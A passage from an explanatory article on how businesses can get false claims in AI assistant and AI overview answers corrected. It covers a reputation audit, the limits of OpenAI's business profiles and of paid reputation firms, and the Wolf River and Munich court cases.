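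Perhaps none of the 24 false claims Empirank found would support a defamation suit, including those it rated high severity. An error about a branch or a service area can send a customer elsewhere even if it contains no accusation against the business.

### Getting an error corrected

Most businesses will therefore have to get errors corrected without going to court. Tandy, Empirank's founder, suggests that a business or its agency first check the name, address, phone number, opening hours, service area and branches in every recommendation it monitors, then make sure that the business's services, credentials and awards match across its own website and reputable third-party profiles. The last steps are to escalate serious errors and, after correcting the sources, ask the assistant the same questions again.

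Tandy sensibly starts with the details most likely to change what a customer does, but the audit does not show that this order finds the most errors. Empirank confirmed nearly all the identity claims it tested and very few of the credentials. It never repeated a question after a correction, so it did not test whether the procedure works.

One new answer is not enough to show that a false claim is gone, because answers vary from run to run. If the claim normally appears in one answer out of five, a single new answer will omit it 80 percent of the time even if nothing has changed. It takes at least 14 new answers to bring the chance that they all omit it below 5 percent.

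OpenAI's main offer to businesses is the profile it introduced in November 2026, though OpenAI does not promise that ChatGPT will use an owner's corrections. The profile is likely to be more useful for correcting a wrong phone number than an invented lawsuit. No study has yet compared ChatGPT's answers before and after owners corrected their profiles.

Paying a reputation firm does not guarantee a fix either. Everything-PR's *Can You Pay to Remove Negative Info From ChatGPT?* (2026) reviewed the published offers of eight reputation brands in November. Some guaranteed to remove web pages or refund the client, but none guaranteed that a particular statement would disappear from AI answers. One of them, NetReputation, tells clients it cannot promise specific wording, permanent results or a timetable. (Everything-PR is a trade site that carries advertising for a public relations agency.) Hartzer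 advises businesses not to pay for a separate AI visibility service until they see a measurement that gives the same result twice.

There is little evidence that correcting sources changes answers. Seer Interactive saw a complaint disappear after it published a reply, but it had no comparison group. The user on OpenAI's forum who corrected the likely source pages still saw the old details.

In the Wolf River and Munich cases, the businesses may have had nothing to correct, because the cited pages did not contain the accusations. The AI apparently produced the accusations by combining information about different companies. A business in that position can publish a clear denial, but only the AI company can change how its system handles the pages.

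Complaints to Google have had mixed results. Google said in a statement about Wolf River that it had "acted quickly to fix it", but a search in November 2025 still produced the false claim, 14 months after Wolf River discovered it. Keene alleges that false statements about him continued long after he reported them. In the Munich case, the publisher complained in writing on 2 February 2026. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred the publisher to an online form. Three weeks later it asked for more information. At some point the overview changed, and a newer version warned users not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

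The change did not end the case. According to SKW Schwarz, the court did not consider switching off one answer enough, because the system could generate similar content again. The publisher could still prove what the original overviews contained because someone had saved copies and emailed them in January, before the text changed.

European data protection law does little to help companies. The Munich court held that the publisher could not rely on the General Data Protection Regulation, which protects individuals. A self-employed plumber who trades under their own name may have a better claim, at least if the false information is about them personally.
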